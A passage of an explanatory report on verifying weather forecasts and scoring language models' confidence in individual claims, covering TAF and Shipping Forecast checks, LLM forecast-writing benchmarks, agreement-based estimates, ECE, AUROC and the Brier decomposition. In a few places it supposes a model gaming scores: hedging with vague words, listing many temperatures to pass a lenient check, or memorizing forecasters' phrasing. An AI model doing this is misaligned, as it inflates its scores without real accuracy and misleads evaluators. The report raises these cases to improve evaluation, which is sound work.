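Other services have found that forecasters tend to be cautious. Boucouvala and McCooey checked forecasts for 14 Greek airports in January 2023 and found that 89 percent of the TEMPO statements about visibility gave values that were too low. The MET Alliance, a group of European aviation weather services, compared the best and worst conditions forecast for each hour with the best and worst observed. At one Austrian airport in the winter of 2008–09, it found that forecasters predicted low visibility too often, mostly through TEMPO and PROB. Neither result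 shows that anyone was trying to game a score. A missed fog can cost an airline far more than an unnecessary warning, and the MET Alliance attributes the pattern to forecasters' wish not to miss such events.

### A parallel with "may" and "sometimes"

Vague words could help a language model in the same way as a long TEMPO helps a forecaster. This is a parallel drawn from the airport case, not a finding about language models. Suppose the biography of Marta Lindqvist states that she "sometimes worked abroad". One week in Zurich would make that true. "Her thesis may have won a prize" is harder still to refute, since it allows for both outcomes. A fact-checker who labels claims true or false could pass both statements, and the model's share of true claims would rise without any gain in knowledge. (Leaving out difficult claims can have the same effect.)

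The second score also has a possible counterpart. Lindqvist received her doctorate in 1938, so the statements that she received it "in the 1930s", "in 1937 or 1938", and "in 1938" are all true. To penalize vagueness, one could spread the probability evenly over the years each statement allows and compute an RPS over the ten years of the decade. With the division by K − 1, the scores are 0.23, 0.03 and 0, so the most precise statement gets the best score.

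Like the second TAF score, this scoring would misrepresent the text, because someone who writes "in the 1930s" has not said that every year is equally likely, and the decade may be all the reader needs. It would therefore work better alongside a true-or-false check than in place of one. Words such as "may" are harder to score because they have no official definition to convert. The number of checks on a biography would also depend on what the model wrote, whereas a TAF covers every half hour of its period.

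### The Shipping Forecast

The Shipping Forecast, which the Met Office writes for Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency, is closer to ordinary prose than a TAF and uses everyday words with fixed meanings. *The promising potential of vision language models* (Steele, Monti and colleagues, 2025) describes its format as a general summary of pressure systems followed by bulletins for 31 sea areas covering the next 24 hours. Each bulletin gives wind direction on an eight-point compass, wind strength on the Beaufort scale, sea state, weather, and visibility in one of four categories.

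Timing phrases divide the 24 hours into shorter periods. Galvin explains in *The Shipping Forecast* that "at first" means within the first 12 hours and "later" means within the last 12. "Occasionally" means for less than half the time, while "at times" describes conditions that come and go but last for more than half the period. For example, a bulletin might read "Tyne, Dogger: southwest 4 or 5, occasionally 6 later". It predicts a southwesterly wind of force 4 or 5 in each area, rising to force 6 for less than half of the last 12 hours. Someone can check that against hourly wind data.

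The Met Office has software that does this kind of interpretation for a related product, the forecast for waters within 12 nautical miles of the coast. *Objective Verification of the UK inshore waters forecast* (Sharpe, 2017) describes how the software turns a forecaster's text into a sequence of ranges for wind speed, wind direction and wave height, then compares each range with the spread of hourly values across the area. The forecaster sees the comparison as a graph soon afterwards and can learn from it. As with TEMPO, a wider range is easier to hit, so readers should consider the share of correct forecasts together with the width of the ranges.

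The forecast also has a word limit. Galvin gives it as 350 words, with an allowance of 20 more, and 380 words for the late-evening issue, which adds the sea area Trafalgar. Forecasters can't write a separate bulletin for every area within this limit, so they group neighbouring areas, which must stay in broadcast order. Grouping tends to favour the strongest wind in the group. If a forecaster expects force 5 in one area and force 7 in the next, a shared bulletin may mention only the 7. The error in the first area then comes from the summary, not from the forecaster's view of the weather. A language model that condenses several uncertain facts into one sentence could introduce errors in the same way.

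The Met Office's *Smarter forecasts, safer seas* reports how often the forecast text was exactly right when checked within each named sea area. The check uses direct observations where they exist and otherwise a detailed computer reconstruction of past conditions.

| Element | Correct in 2014 | Correct in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Wind direction | 82% | 88% |
| Wind speed | 72% | 82% |
| Sea state | 64% | 75% |

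Accuracy also varies by place. In the most recent 12 months, wind speed forecasts were correct 71 percent of the time in the Irish Sea and 89 percent in Sole, south-west of Britain. These figures measure accuracy, not calibration, because the bulletins rarely include probabilities. A service can still score the parts of a hand-written text separately each year and see which parts and places need work. A single figure for the whole bulletin would not show the 13-point gap between sea state and wind direction forecasts in 2024.

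The same page describes a prototype that writes a complete first draft from model data. Forecasters currently start from the previous issue, which is six hours old. In trials, the automated text was as accurate as text written by Met Office meteorologists, who would still edit the draft and add detail.

### Language models as forecast writers

The Met Office has also tried language models for this task in a separate project, though its staff have no current plans to use AI to produce the Shipping Forecast. Steele and colleagues tested one model that received the weather data as text and another that received it as short videos. They scored each bulletin on exact word matches with the forecaster's version. Their measure, the F1 score, combines the share of the model's words that matched and the share of the forecaster's words that the model reproduced. The text-based model scored 62 percent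 and the video-based one 52 percent.

These percentages measure agreement with a forecaster's wording, not with the weather, so they cannot be compared with the accuracy figures for the human forecasts. Steele and colleagues found that training the video model for longer usually improved the word score even after performance on validation data had begun to worsen. They attribute this to better memorization of exact word patterns. A model can therefore raise its word score by learning the forecasters' usual phrasing.

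The Area Forecast Discussion is a longer text in which US National Weather Service meteorologists explain what weather they expect and why. *SynopticBench* (Higgins, Mamalakis and Agarwal, 2026) collected about 1.37 million of these discussions and had models write new ones from weather maps. Its own score measures whether a model places high-pressure and low-pressure systems in the same regions as the forecaster did. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.201 for individual discussions, the same as a baseline that ignored the maps and picked a random past discussion from the same office and month. The baseline resembles a forecaster who always states the base rate, and by this measure Gemini showed no skill beyond it. When another language model judged the discussions, however, Gemini scored 0.42 and the baseline 0.24.

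Singh, Luitel and colleagues (2026), in *AFDBench*, gave models numerical data from Google's WeatherNext 2 forecasting system instead of maps. They gathered 7,732 discussions from 13 offices, written between January and April 2026, and kept 1,033 from Boston and from Morristown, Tennessee, for testing. They used three measures:

- Met-Align is the share of two-digit and three-digit numbers in the forecaster's text that also appear in the model's.
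- Style-Align is the share of the technical terms in the forecaster's text, from a list of 11 such as "trough" and "advection", that the model also uses.
- Input-Grounding averages three checks against the input data, on temperature, wind direction and air pressure.

They then used reinforcement learning to train a small open model with 7 billion parameters, rewarding it for matching the input data and following the format and vocabulary of a discussion.

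| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Met-Align | 14.05% | 13.73% |
| Style-Align | 0.318 | 0.619 |
| Input-Grounding | 0.881 | 0.940 |

The model's writing became more like a forecaster's, but its numbers matched the forecaster's no more often than before. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the input, which covered a single time step, while discussions written by human forecasters cover several days ahead. The study tested only open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about what the strongest current models could do.

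Met-Align also doesn't account for what the numbers refer to. One discussion from Des Moines forecasts winds of 15 to 25 mph, gusts of 30 to 40 mph, and highs from near 40 to near 50 degrees. A model that predicted highs of 15 to 25 degrees and winds of 40 to 50 mph would match four of the five distinct numbers in that passage and get the weather badly wrong.

The temperature check has the same weakness as a long TEMPO. A forecast gets full marks if any number in it is within 3°F of the input temperature, so a model could pass on almost any day by listing ten temperatures spaced to cover every value from 30 to 90°F. Singh and colleagues raise this possibility because the training reward for temperature used a similar rule and was at its maximum from the first step. They take the high Input-Grounding score on the two unseen offices as a sign that the model was using its input data. This is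 weak evidence, because Input-Grounding applies the same lenient rule and a list of temperatures would pass there too.

None of the three measures compares the forecast with the weather that followed, and the model gives no probabilities to score. If the forecaster's predicted high was wrong, a model that repeated it would get a better Met-Align score than one that gave the correct figure. Singh and colleagues list verification against observations among the steps needed before a model could write first drafts for forecasters to refine.

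## How is confidence in single claims estimated, and how well does it work?

A paragraph from a language model doesn't answer a fixed list of questions, so researchers split it into claims after the model has written it, assign each claim a confidence, and label each one true or false. The better methods usually give true claims higher confidence than false ones, but the confidence values are seldom accurate probabilities.

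### From a paragraph to labelled claims

A language model usually splits the text into claims. Bouchard and colleagues tell it to write each claim as a sentence that makes sense on its own. For example, "Her thesis, on the corrosion of copper roofs, won the Bergman Prize" becomes "Marta Lindqvist's thesis was on the corrosion of copper roofs" and "Marta Lindqvist's thesis won the Bergman Prize".

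A model labels each claim by comparing it with a reference text, such as the Wikipedia article on the subject, and deciding whether the text supports it. A true claim therefore counts as false if the text omits it. Mistakes in splitting and labelling affect every score that researchers compute from the labels.

The confidence estimate for a claim has to come from the model's own behaviour, without the reference text. Otherwise it would not help with claims that nobody has checked.

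### Five kinds of estimate

The estimate that needs the least computation uses the token probabilities that the model computed while writing. Liu and colleagues use a second model to find the text that expresses each claim, then take the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Suppose four tokens express the claim that Lindqvist finished her doctorate in 1938, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.60. The geometric mean is (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.60)^(1/4) = 0.86. Other ways to combine the four probabilities include the plain average (0.88), the highest value (0.99) and the product (0.55). Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) test some form of all three in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*.

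One can also ask the model. It can state a percentage next to each claim as it writes, or answer a separate question about the claim afterwards. A common form of the second approach, known as P(True), asks whether the claim is true and reads the probabilities of the two possible next words:

P(True) = p("True") / [p("True") + p("False")].

If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.60 and "False" 0.20, with the rest on other words, P(True) is 0.75.

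Another approach is to give the model the same prompt several more times and see how often the claim comes back. This resembles an ensemble weather forecast, in which the share of model runs with rain serves as the probability of rain. For a claim s and m other responses y₁ to yₘ, Bouchard and colleagues define

agreement(s) = [η(y₁, s) + … + η(yₘ, s)] / m,

where η measures how well a response supports the claim, from 0 to 1. A small model trained to compare texts supplies the measurement. It estimates the probability that the response implies the claim (pₑ), the probability that it contradicts the claim (p_c), and the probability that it does neither.

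Take the claim about 1938 and ten other responses, with invented values for the two probabilities.

| Other responses | pₑ | p_c |
|---|---|---|
| Six give 1938 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Two give another year | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Two leave out the date | 0.03 | 0.05 |

If η is pₑ, the agreement score is

(6 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.03) / 10 = 0.58.

If η is 1 − p_c, which counts anything except contradiction as support, the score is 0.79. A third version, pₑ / (pₑ + p_c), gives 0.67. The versions differ mainly in how they treat the two responses that leave out the date. The first counts the omission as a lack of support, while the second counts it as almost full support.

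Ten samples also give only a rough estimate of how often the model would give a particular answer. If it would give 1938 in 60 percent of all its responses, the share in a set of ten typically differs from that figure by about 15 percentage points. Even an exact figure would measure only how often the model repeats the date, which may not match how often such dates are correct.

A fourth kind of estimate turns the claim into a question, such as "When did Marta Lindqvist finish her doctorate?", and asks the model several times without showing it the paragraph. The score is the average similarity between the first answer and the others. This works badly for claims that do not correspond to a question with one right answer. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor." Ryan has also worked as a comedian, writer and presenter, so the question "What was Katherine Ryan's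 profession?" can produce different answers that are all correct. Asking "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids this problem but reveals the answer.

The last kind collects the claims from all the sampled responses and draws a network. Each claim and each response is a point, and a line joins a claim to every response that implies it. Claims near the centre of the network get higher confidence. One measure of this is closeness, which for m responses and n different claims is

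closeness(s) = [m + 2(n − 1)] / (total number of steps from s to all other points).

The numerator is the smallest possible total number of steps, reached when the claim is one step from each response and two steps from each other claim. Here is an invented network with four responses and four claims.

| Claim | Found in responses | Agreement | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was a chemist | 1, 2, 3 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
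| She studied at Uppsala | 1, 4 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Her thesis won a prize | 3 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| She had two sons | 4 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

The claims about the prize and the sons each appear in one response, so their agreement scores are equal. The prize claim has higher closeness because it appears in the same response as the claim that she was a chemist, which also appears in two other responses.

### Which estimates pick out the false claims?

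Bouchard and colleagues compared most of these estimates on 900 prompts, of which 500 asked for a biography and 400 for facts about a chemical element, a scientific law, a nerve or a mountain. They tested five models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. For each prompt, each model wrote one response to be scored and ten more for comparison. The responses averaged about 25 claims, of which 65 to 79 percent were true, depending on the model and the kind of prompt.

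The table shows the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one. Each range covers the five models and uses the best version of each estimate for each model.

| Estimate | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Network position | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Agreement | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Stated confidence | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 |
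| Questions | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

The best estimate for each model and kind of prompt scored between 0.67 and 0.80. Even at 0.80, when a true claim is compared with a false one, the false claim gets a higher confidence score a fifth of the time.

Agreement never scored more than 0.01 below the best estimate, and it needs fewer model calls than the alternatives. With ten samples and 25 claims, it needs about 11 extra calls per response, compared with 31 for the network and 176 for the questions. Fewer than ten samples may be enough, since going from one to three raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.07, but going beyond five added less than 0.01.

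The version of agreement that treats omission of a claim as a lack of support did best in all ten combinations of model and prompt type. This suggests that a claim the model often leaves out is more likely to be false, even if no other response contradicts it. However, this version will also tend to give low confidence to true but minor details.

Scoring whole sentences was harder, perhaps because a sentence that mixes true and false claims has no clear degree of support. The best AUROC for sentences was 0.72.

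These experiments did not include the token probabilities of each claim's span. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) tested them alongside agreement on 50 biographies and 50 broader topics. Three estimates built on token probabilities averaged 0.62 to 0.65 on the biographies and 0.53 to 0.55 on the other topics, barely better than chance. Agreement, with only five samples per prompt, averaged 0.83 on the biographies and 0.72 on the other topics. The averages cover slightly different sets of models because token probabilities were unavailable for GPT-4o, but agreement also did better on every model that had both.

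Agreement between responses can also mislead, because a model can repeat the same mistake. Fan and colleagues describe a model that gets a person's profession wrong and then invents biographical details to fit it. Its other responses give much the same account, so the false claims support each other. When asked directly about the profession, however, the model gives inconsistent answers.

They therefore combined agreement with a second measure based on questions. The model answers up to three questions about each claim without seeing the biography, then estimates how far its answers contradict what the biography has said up to that point. Contradictions lower the confidence assigned to the claim and, with a weight that fades with distance, to the claims that follow it. The combined method averaged 0.86 on biographies and 0.74 on the other topics, about two points better than the best simpler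 method. It used 47 percent more tokens than the network method and brought no improvement for GPT-4o on biographies.

### Good order, poor probabilities

An estimate can rank claims well and still be badly calibrated. Bouchard and colleagues tested PageRank, which scores each point in a network by the share of visits it would get from a random walk along the lines. The scores add up to 1, so in a network of around a hundred points a typical score is about 0.01. On Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, PageRank had an AUROC of 0.77 but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.71, because it gave the claims confidences close to zero although 72 percent of them were true.

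Few of the estimates had an ECE below 0.1. The best version of agreement had an ECE of 0.10 to 0.15 on biographies and 0.14 to 0.17 on science and geography. To see what errors of this size mean, we can compare the Brier scores of this version with those of a forecaster who gives every claim the same probability, the model's overall share of true claims (the base rate).

| Model | Biographies: base rate only | Biographies: agreement | Science and geography: base rate only | Science and geography: agreement |
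|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

The base-rate columns give b(1 − b), the score from always forecasting b, the published share of true claims. On science and geography, agreement never beats this constant forecast. It ranks true claims above false ones about 70 percent of the time, but its calibration errors worsen its score more than this ranking ability improves it. The comparison somewhat favors the constant forecast, because b comes from the labels and a user would not know it in advance.

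A low ECE can be misleading too. The lowest ECE in the claim-level results was 0.06, for Llama 4's stated confidence on science and geography. Its Brier score was 0.19, hardly better than the 0.20 for always stating the base rate.

With some labelled claims, one can correct the probabilities afterwards. If claims with an agreement of about 0.6 are true 75 percent of the time, their corrected confidence is 0.75. Amit and colleagues tried several such corrections on a different set of tasks. Sorting the scores into bins and replacing each score with the observed accuracy of its bin gave the lowest ECE but reduced the AUROC, partly because it gives all scores in a bin the same value and so erases their order.

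### Deleting claims and averaging scores

Ranking claims by confidence is enough for some purposes. Bouchard and colleagues deleted the less confident half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, and the share of true claims rose from 72 to about 90 percent. For every 100 original claims, this removed about 23 of the 28 false ones, but also about 27 of the 72 true ones. A model then rewrites the remaining claims as fluent text, which leaves the reader no sign of doubt. Bouchard and colleagues warn that people may trust such text too much, though their software also returns the original response and all the scores.

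The claim scores can also help predict which responses contain more errors. On biographies, a response's average agreement score correlated with its share of true claims at 0.56 to 0.73, depending on the model. On science and geography, the correlation was only 0.09 to 0.50, and the best estimate for each model reached 0.37 to 0.62. Averaging cancels some of the noise in individual scores, but it can't correct a tendency to score a whole response too high or too low.

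The lowest claim score did worse than the average because it depends on a single claim out of about 25. Suppose one in ten true claims is a detail that no other response mentions, so its agreement score is near zero. If such details occur independently, a response with 25 true claims would have a 93 percent chance of containing at least one. The lowest score would then be near zero for almost every response, including those with no errors.

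### Answers with only one correct text

Biographies are hard to label, and labelling errors make it harder to compare confidence estimates. Amit and colleagues calculate that if a tenth of the labels were wrong at random, an estimate with a perfect AUROC of 1 would appear to score only 0.90. Their benchmark, SALT, avoids this problem by using prompts that require long answers with exactly one correct text. A program generates the prompts and compares each part of the model's answer with the correct text.

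| Task | What the model has to write | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | Every number in the product of two matrices | 863 |
| Kronecker product | Every entry of one matrix times every entry of another | 8,618 |
| Code | The output of a Python function for a given input | 1,934 |
| Logic | Every variable whose truth value follows from the given formulas | 8,410 |
| DNA | The partner of each letter in a sequence (A with T, C with G) | 28,972 |
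| Word collection | All words of one kind in a passage, such as colours, in order | 6,000 |

The units are the smallest parts that mean something alone, such as one number in a matrix. They stand in for claims, though confidence in them may behave differently from confidence in claims in ordinary prose. The 1,748 prompts went to more than 50 models, from small open ones with half a billion parameters to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Even the DNA task was difficult for many of them, and on average 38 percent of units were correct.

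Most of the confidence estimates were formulas based on token probabilities. They worked better than asking the models for their confidence, for both ranking and calibration. Token probabilities worked poorly on biographies, and the difference is possibly because a SALT answer allows no choice of wording. If only "135" is right, a low probability for "135" cannot result from the model dividing probability between two wordings of the same answer.

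The sum of the log probabilities, which ranks units in the same order as the product, was the best formula for ranking, while the highest token probability in the unit was best for calibration by a small margin. When Amit and colleagues compared the formulas on two established tests, their order from best to worst was similar on AIME, a mathematics competition, but not on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, so the best formula for one task may not suit another.

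Even so, ranking single units was hard. When Amit and colleagues compared only units from the same response, the AUROC for many models was between 0.45 and 0.7. When they compared across all responses to a task, ranking was significantly better for whole lines, such as a row of a matrix, than for single units. Token probabilities may therefore help someone choose which row to recheck, but be of little help in finding the wrong number in it.

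### Reasoning and ranking

Models that reason step by step before answering gave more accurate answers but ranked them less well by confidence. Amit and colleagues compared pairs of models with the same design and size, only one of which was trained to reason. They also compared ordinary models with and without an instruction to reason first. Only the final answer counted, not the reasoning.

Reasoning raised the share of correct units by about 78 percent relative to the ordinary model. The size of the harm to ranking is less clear because the paper gives two sets of figures. The main results show a 23 percent fall in AUROC, while an appendix gives median falls of about 5 percent for reasoning models, 2 percent for the instruction, and 12 percent for both together. From a starting AUROC of 0.75, a 23 percent fall would leave 0.58, close to chance, while a 5 percent fall would leave 0.71.

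One possible explanation is that a reasoning model has largely settled its answer before it starts writing the final version. Writing that version is then mostly copying, so the tokens get high probabilities whether the answer is right or wrong. If so, the useful signs of uncertainty may be in the reasoning, which these estimates don't use.

Reasoning models were also better calibrated, but in a statistical analysis their greater accuracy explained the difference. Greater accuracy might not keep bringing better calibration as models improve. More accurate models were better calibrated among those with fewer than 60 percent of units correct, but worse calibrated among the 16 above that level.

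### How early errors affect later ones

In SALT, units that came after many errors were usually wrong. When 15 percent of the earlier units were wrong, the next one was correct only about half the time. A hard prompt produces many errors throughout, so this pattern alone does not show that errors cause more errors. The scoring also contributes to the pattern, since a model that skips one unit puts all the later ones in the wrong place.

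Amit and colleagues therefore edited the models' own answers. They used the DNA task, in which each letter depends on only one letter of the prompt, so an earlier mistake gives no logical reason for a later one. They chose a position in an answer, replaced some earlier correct letters with wrong ones or the reverse, and had the model write the next letter again.

Adding errors lowered the chance of a correct next letter by 23 percentage points on average, while correcting errors raised it by 12. The share of errors in the whole answer so far mattered about twice as much as the share in the last ten letters. Perhaps the models use what they have already written to keep their place in the sequence, and errors make them lose it.

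Accuracy also fell as answers grew longer, even with the share of earlier errors held constant. Nearly all of the decline came within the first 67 letters. Amit and colleagues treat the decline with length as an association because they did not vary length experimentally.

Across SALT as a whole, confidence did not change enough to match these changes in accuracy. The ECE of the average token probability rose from about 0.2 near the start of an answer to more than 0.5 near the end. Uncorrected token probabilities would therefore mislead a reader most in the last part of a long answer.

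### Asking newer models how sure they are

The models in Bouchard and colleagues' comparison are now well behind the best available, and stated confidence may have improved since. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* tested two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash, on 99 trivia questions. Their stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.94 for Sonnet and 0.96 for DeepSeek, while agreement with three further answers had an AUROC of 0.79 and 0.77. Stated confidence therefore did better than agreement on these questions, the reverse of the result on biographies.

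Part of the difference may come from using only three extra answers, which limits the agreement score to four values. But the models also repeated their mistakes. All three extra answers agreed with the original for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. With so few errors, the exact AUROC figures are uncertain.

The wording of the request also affected the confidence. The study repeated the request for the same fixed answers, once in different words and once asking for the probability that the answer was wrong instead of right. Confidence changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and 4 to 9 percent of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. Showing only claims above 0.8 would therefore produce a somewhat different text depending on the wording.

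A model's confidence in an answer also depends on whether the answer is presented as its own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open models multiple-choice questions with an answer already filled in, either as the model's own reply or as an answer from the user. The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, by 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage, and 27 for phrases such as "very high".

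Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model for its confidence, which improved calibration in their tests. However, they showed the models all four options for each question in turn, so three of every four answers were wrong and lower confidence was usually more accurate. Most claims in a typical biography are true, so the same method could make confidence in them too low. Nobody has reported testing it on claims from long responses.

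There is little evidence on stated confidence in longer text from the newer models. In the same study as the trivia questions, DeepSeek Flash wrote five claims about each of 20 people and gave its confidence in each claim. Of the 88 claims that could be settled from Wikipedia, 83 were true and five were false. The average confidence was 0.92 for the true claims and 0.83 for the false ones, and the AUROC was 0.88. That is far above the 0.59 to 0.69 for stated confidence in the larger comparison, but AUROC is calculated from pairs of true and false claims, and each false claim here appears in a fifth of the pairs, so changing one label could change the result considerably. The task was also easier, since the model could choose the five claims it knew best about each person.

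## How should confidence in single claims be graded?

Suppose researchers split biographies written by a model into 1,000 claims, record the model's confidence in each, and label each one true or false. The model uses only two confidence values, 0.9 and 0.5.

| Confidence | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 516 | 84 | 600 |
| 0.5 | 204 | 196 | 400 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

Dividing the four inner counts by 1,000 gives the joint distribution of confidence and truth, which is how often each combination occurs. *A general framework for forecast verification* (Murphy and Winkler, 1987) bases forecast evaluation on this distribution. Calibration, resolution, the Brier score, the expected calibration error (ECE) and the AUROC all follow from it.

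One can read the table along the rows or down the columns. Along the rows, 86 percent of the claims at 0.9 are true and 51 percent of those at 0.5, and the model used the two values for 60 and 40 percent of its claims. Down the columns, 71.7 percent of the true claims got 0.9 but only 30 percent of the false ones did, and 72 percent of all claims are true. With c for confidence and y for the outcome, the two readings are

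P(c, y) = P(y given c) × P(c) = P(c given y) × P(y).

Murphy and Winkler call the first product the calibration-refinement factorization and the second the likelihood-base rate factorization. Either one, taken whole, reproduces the table.

ECE comes from the rows:

0.6 × |0.9 − 0.86| + 0.4 × |0.5 − 0.51| = 0.028.

AUROC, calculated from the columns, is the probability that a random true claim has higher confidence than a random false one, with ties counted as half. The true claim has higher confidence with probability 0.717 × 0.7 = 0.502, and the two tie with probability 0.413, so the AUROC is 0.502 + 0.413/2 ≈ 0.71.

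Neither ECE nor AUROC is enough on its own. If 72 percent of claims are true, a model that gives every claim 0.72 has an ECE of 0 but no resolution. AUROC depends only on the order of the values, so dividing every confidence by ten leaves it unchanged. It also doesn't depend on the base rate. Suppose the model moves to a harder subject where half of its claims are true, but still gives 0.9 to 71.7 percent of the true claims and 30 percent of the false ones. The AUROC remains 0.71, but only 70 percent of the claims at 0.9 are now true, and the ECE rises from 0.028 to 0.20.

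In *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* (1992), Murphy and Winkler recommend examining these distributions instead of relying on a few overall measures. For a model that uses only a few confidence values, this means publishing the table so that readers can compute any score they prefer.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score reflects both calibration and resolution, and a formula that Allan Murphy published in 1973 shows how much each contributes. Group the claims by confidence. Let wₖ be the share of claims with confidence pₖ, let oₖ be the share of those that are true, and let b be the base rate. Within one group, the average squared error is

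(pₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ).

This is the identity that showed why exaggeration does not pay, with an observed frequency in place of a belief. Averaging over the groups gives

Brier = Σ wₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² + Σ wₖoₖ(1 − oₖ).

The oₖ average to b, so the second sum equals b − Σ wₖoₖ². The spread of the oₖ around b is Σ wₖ(oₖ − b)² = Σ wₖoₖ² − b². Substituting one into the other gives

Brier = Σ wₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ wₖ(oₖ − b)² + b(1 − b)

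= reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Despite its name, a high reliability term is bad, because it measures miscalibration. High resolution is good. Uncertainty depends only on the claims, and it equals the score for always stating the base rate. For the model in the table,

- reliability = 0.6 × 0.04² + 0.4 × 0.01² = 0.0010
- resolution = 0.6 × 0.14² + 0.4 × 0.21² = 0.0294
- uncertainty = 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016

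and the Brier score is 0.0010 − 0.0294 + 0.2016 = 0.1732. The next table compares the model with three alternatives for the same 1,000 claims. The last column is the skill score, the proportion by which a forecast improves on always stating the base rate.

| Confidence values | ECE | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Brier | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 for every claim | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.2016 | 0% |
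| 0.9 or 0.5 | 0.028 | 0.71 | 0.0010 | 0.0294 | 0.1732 | 14% |
| 0.86 or 0.51 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.0294 | 0.1722 | 15% |
| 0.09 or 0.05 | 0.646 | 0.71 | 0.4404 | 0.0294 | 0.6126 | −204% |

ECE alone would rank the top row above the second, and AUROC alone would not distinguish between the last three rows.

Real methods can come close to the extreme case of the constant forecast. Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite answer questions about images and sound and rate its confidence on a five-level scale. They then corrected the ratings with a curve fitted to other questions. The ECE fell from 0.25 to 0.009, so the corrected ratings were nearly right on average, but the AUROC was only 0.53, which means they barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

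Correcting the values in this way, known as recalibration, reduces only the reliability term. In *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) prove this for every proper score and divide the remaining loss into two parts. The first arises when the model gives the same confidence to claims with different chances of being true, even though it had the information to separate them. The second would remain even if the model used all its information.

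In the example, perfect recalibration improves the Brier score only from 0.1732 to 0.1722. But suppose the 400 claims given a confidence of 0.5 consist of 200 about people's careers, of which 85 percent are true, and 200 about exact dates, of which 17 percent are true. Giving each kind its own confidence value would lower the score to 0.126. Recalibration cannot achieve this because it moves all 400 claims to the same new value. The confidence estimate itself would have to depend on the kind of claim.

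### What skill is measured against

The general formula for skill is

skill = 1 − (score of the forecast) / (score of a reference forecast),

for scores such as Brier's where a perfect forecast gets 0. Skill is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that only matches the reference, and negative for anything worse. With the base rate as reference, Murphy's formula turns it into (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty, so a model beats the base rate only if its resolution exceeds its miscalibration. The choice of score matters too. By the logarithmic score, the model with 0.9 and 0.5 has a skill of 11 percent instead of 14.

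Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen warn that a skill score can be improper even when the score it is based on is proper. Suppose each response makes three claims, each with an independent 0.8 chance of being true, and researchers average the skill scores of individual responses, using each response's own base rate as the reference. They have to drop responses whose claims are all true or all false, because the reference score is 0 and they can't divide by it. Of the remaining responses, 80 percent have two true claims and 20 percent have one, so the average share of true claims is 0.6. A model that states the correct probability, 0.8, therefore gets a worse average skill score than one that states 0.6. Researchers should instead average the Brier scores over all responses and then divide once by the reference score, preferably using a base rate taken from other data.

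Small differences in skill also deserve suspicion. In a simulation by Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen with 1,000 forecasts, two of the three scores ranked the true probability distribution only third out of five. With a million forecasts, all three scores put the distributions in the expected order. A thousand claims may provide less evidence than a thousand separate forecasts, because claims in one response can be wrong together. A later section covers error bars for such claims.

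### How the choice of bins affects ECE

Most confidence estimates take many different values, and often no two claims have the same one. The ECE depends on where the bins begin and end. Suppose a model gives 100 claims a confidence of 0.62 and 40 percent of them are true, and gives another 100 claims 0.68 and 90 percent of them are true. With bins 0.1 wide, all 200 claims fall into one bin. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.65, so the ECE is 0. With bins 0.05 wide, the groups separate and the ECE is 0.22.

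Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because they can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 250 independent claims, spread evenly over ten bins, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.06. With 2,500 claims, it would produce about 0.02. An ECE of 0.06 is therefore consistent with perfect calibration at 250 claims but suggests miscalibration at 2,500.

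Weather forecasters have the same difficulty with reliability diagrams. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, used 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, from July to September 2016. For one forecasting method, diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 bins looked drastically different. The ten-bin diagram had a sharp spike near 0.25, caused by a bin with few forecasts.

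Their solution, isotonic regression, lets the data determine the bins. It assumes only that a claim with higher confidence should never have a lower chance of being true. The claims are listed from lowest to highest confidence, with a 1 under each true claim and a 0 under each false one. Wherever a value is followed by a lower one, the two merge into their average, and merging continues until the values never fall from left to right. Here is the procedure for ten claims.

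| | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
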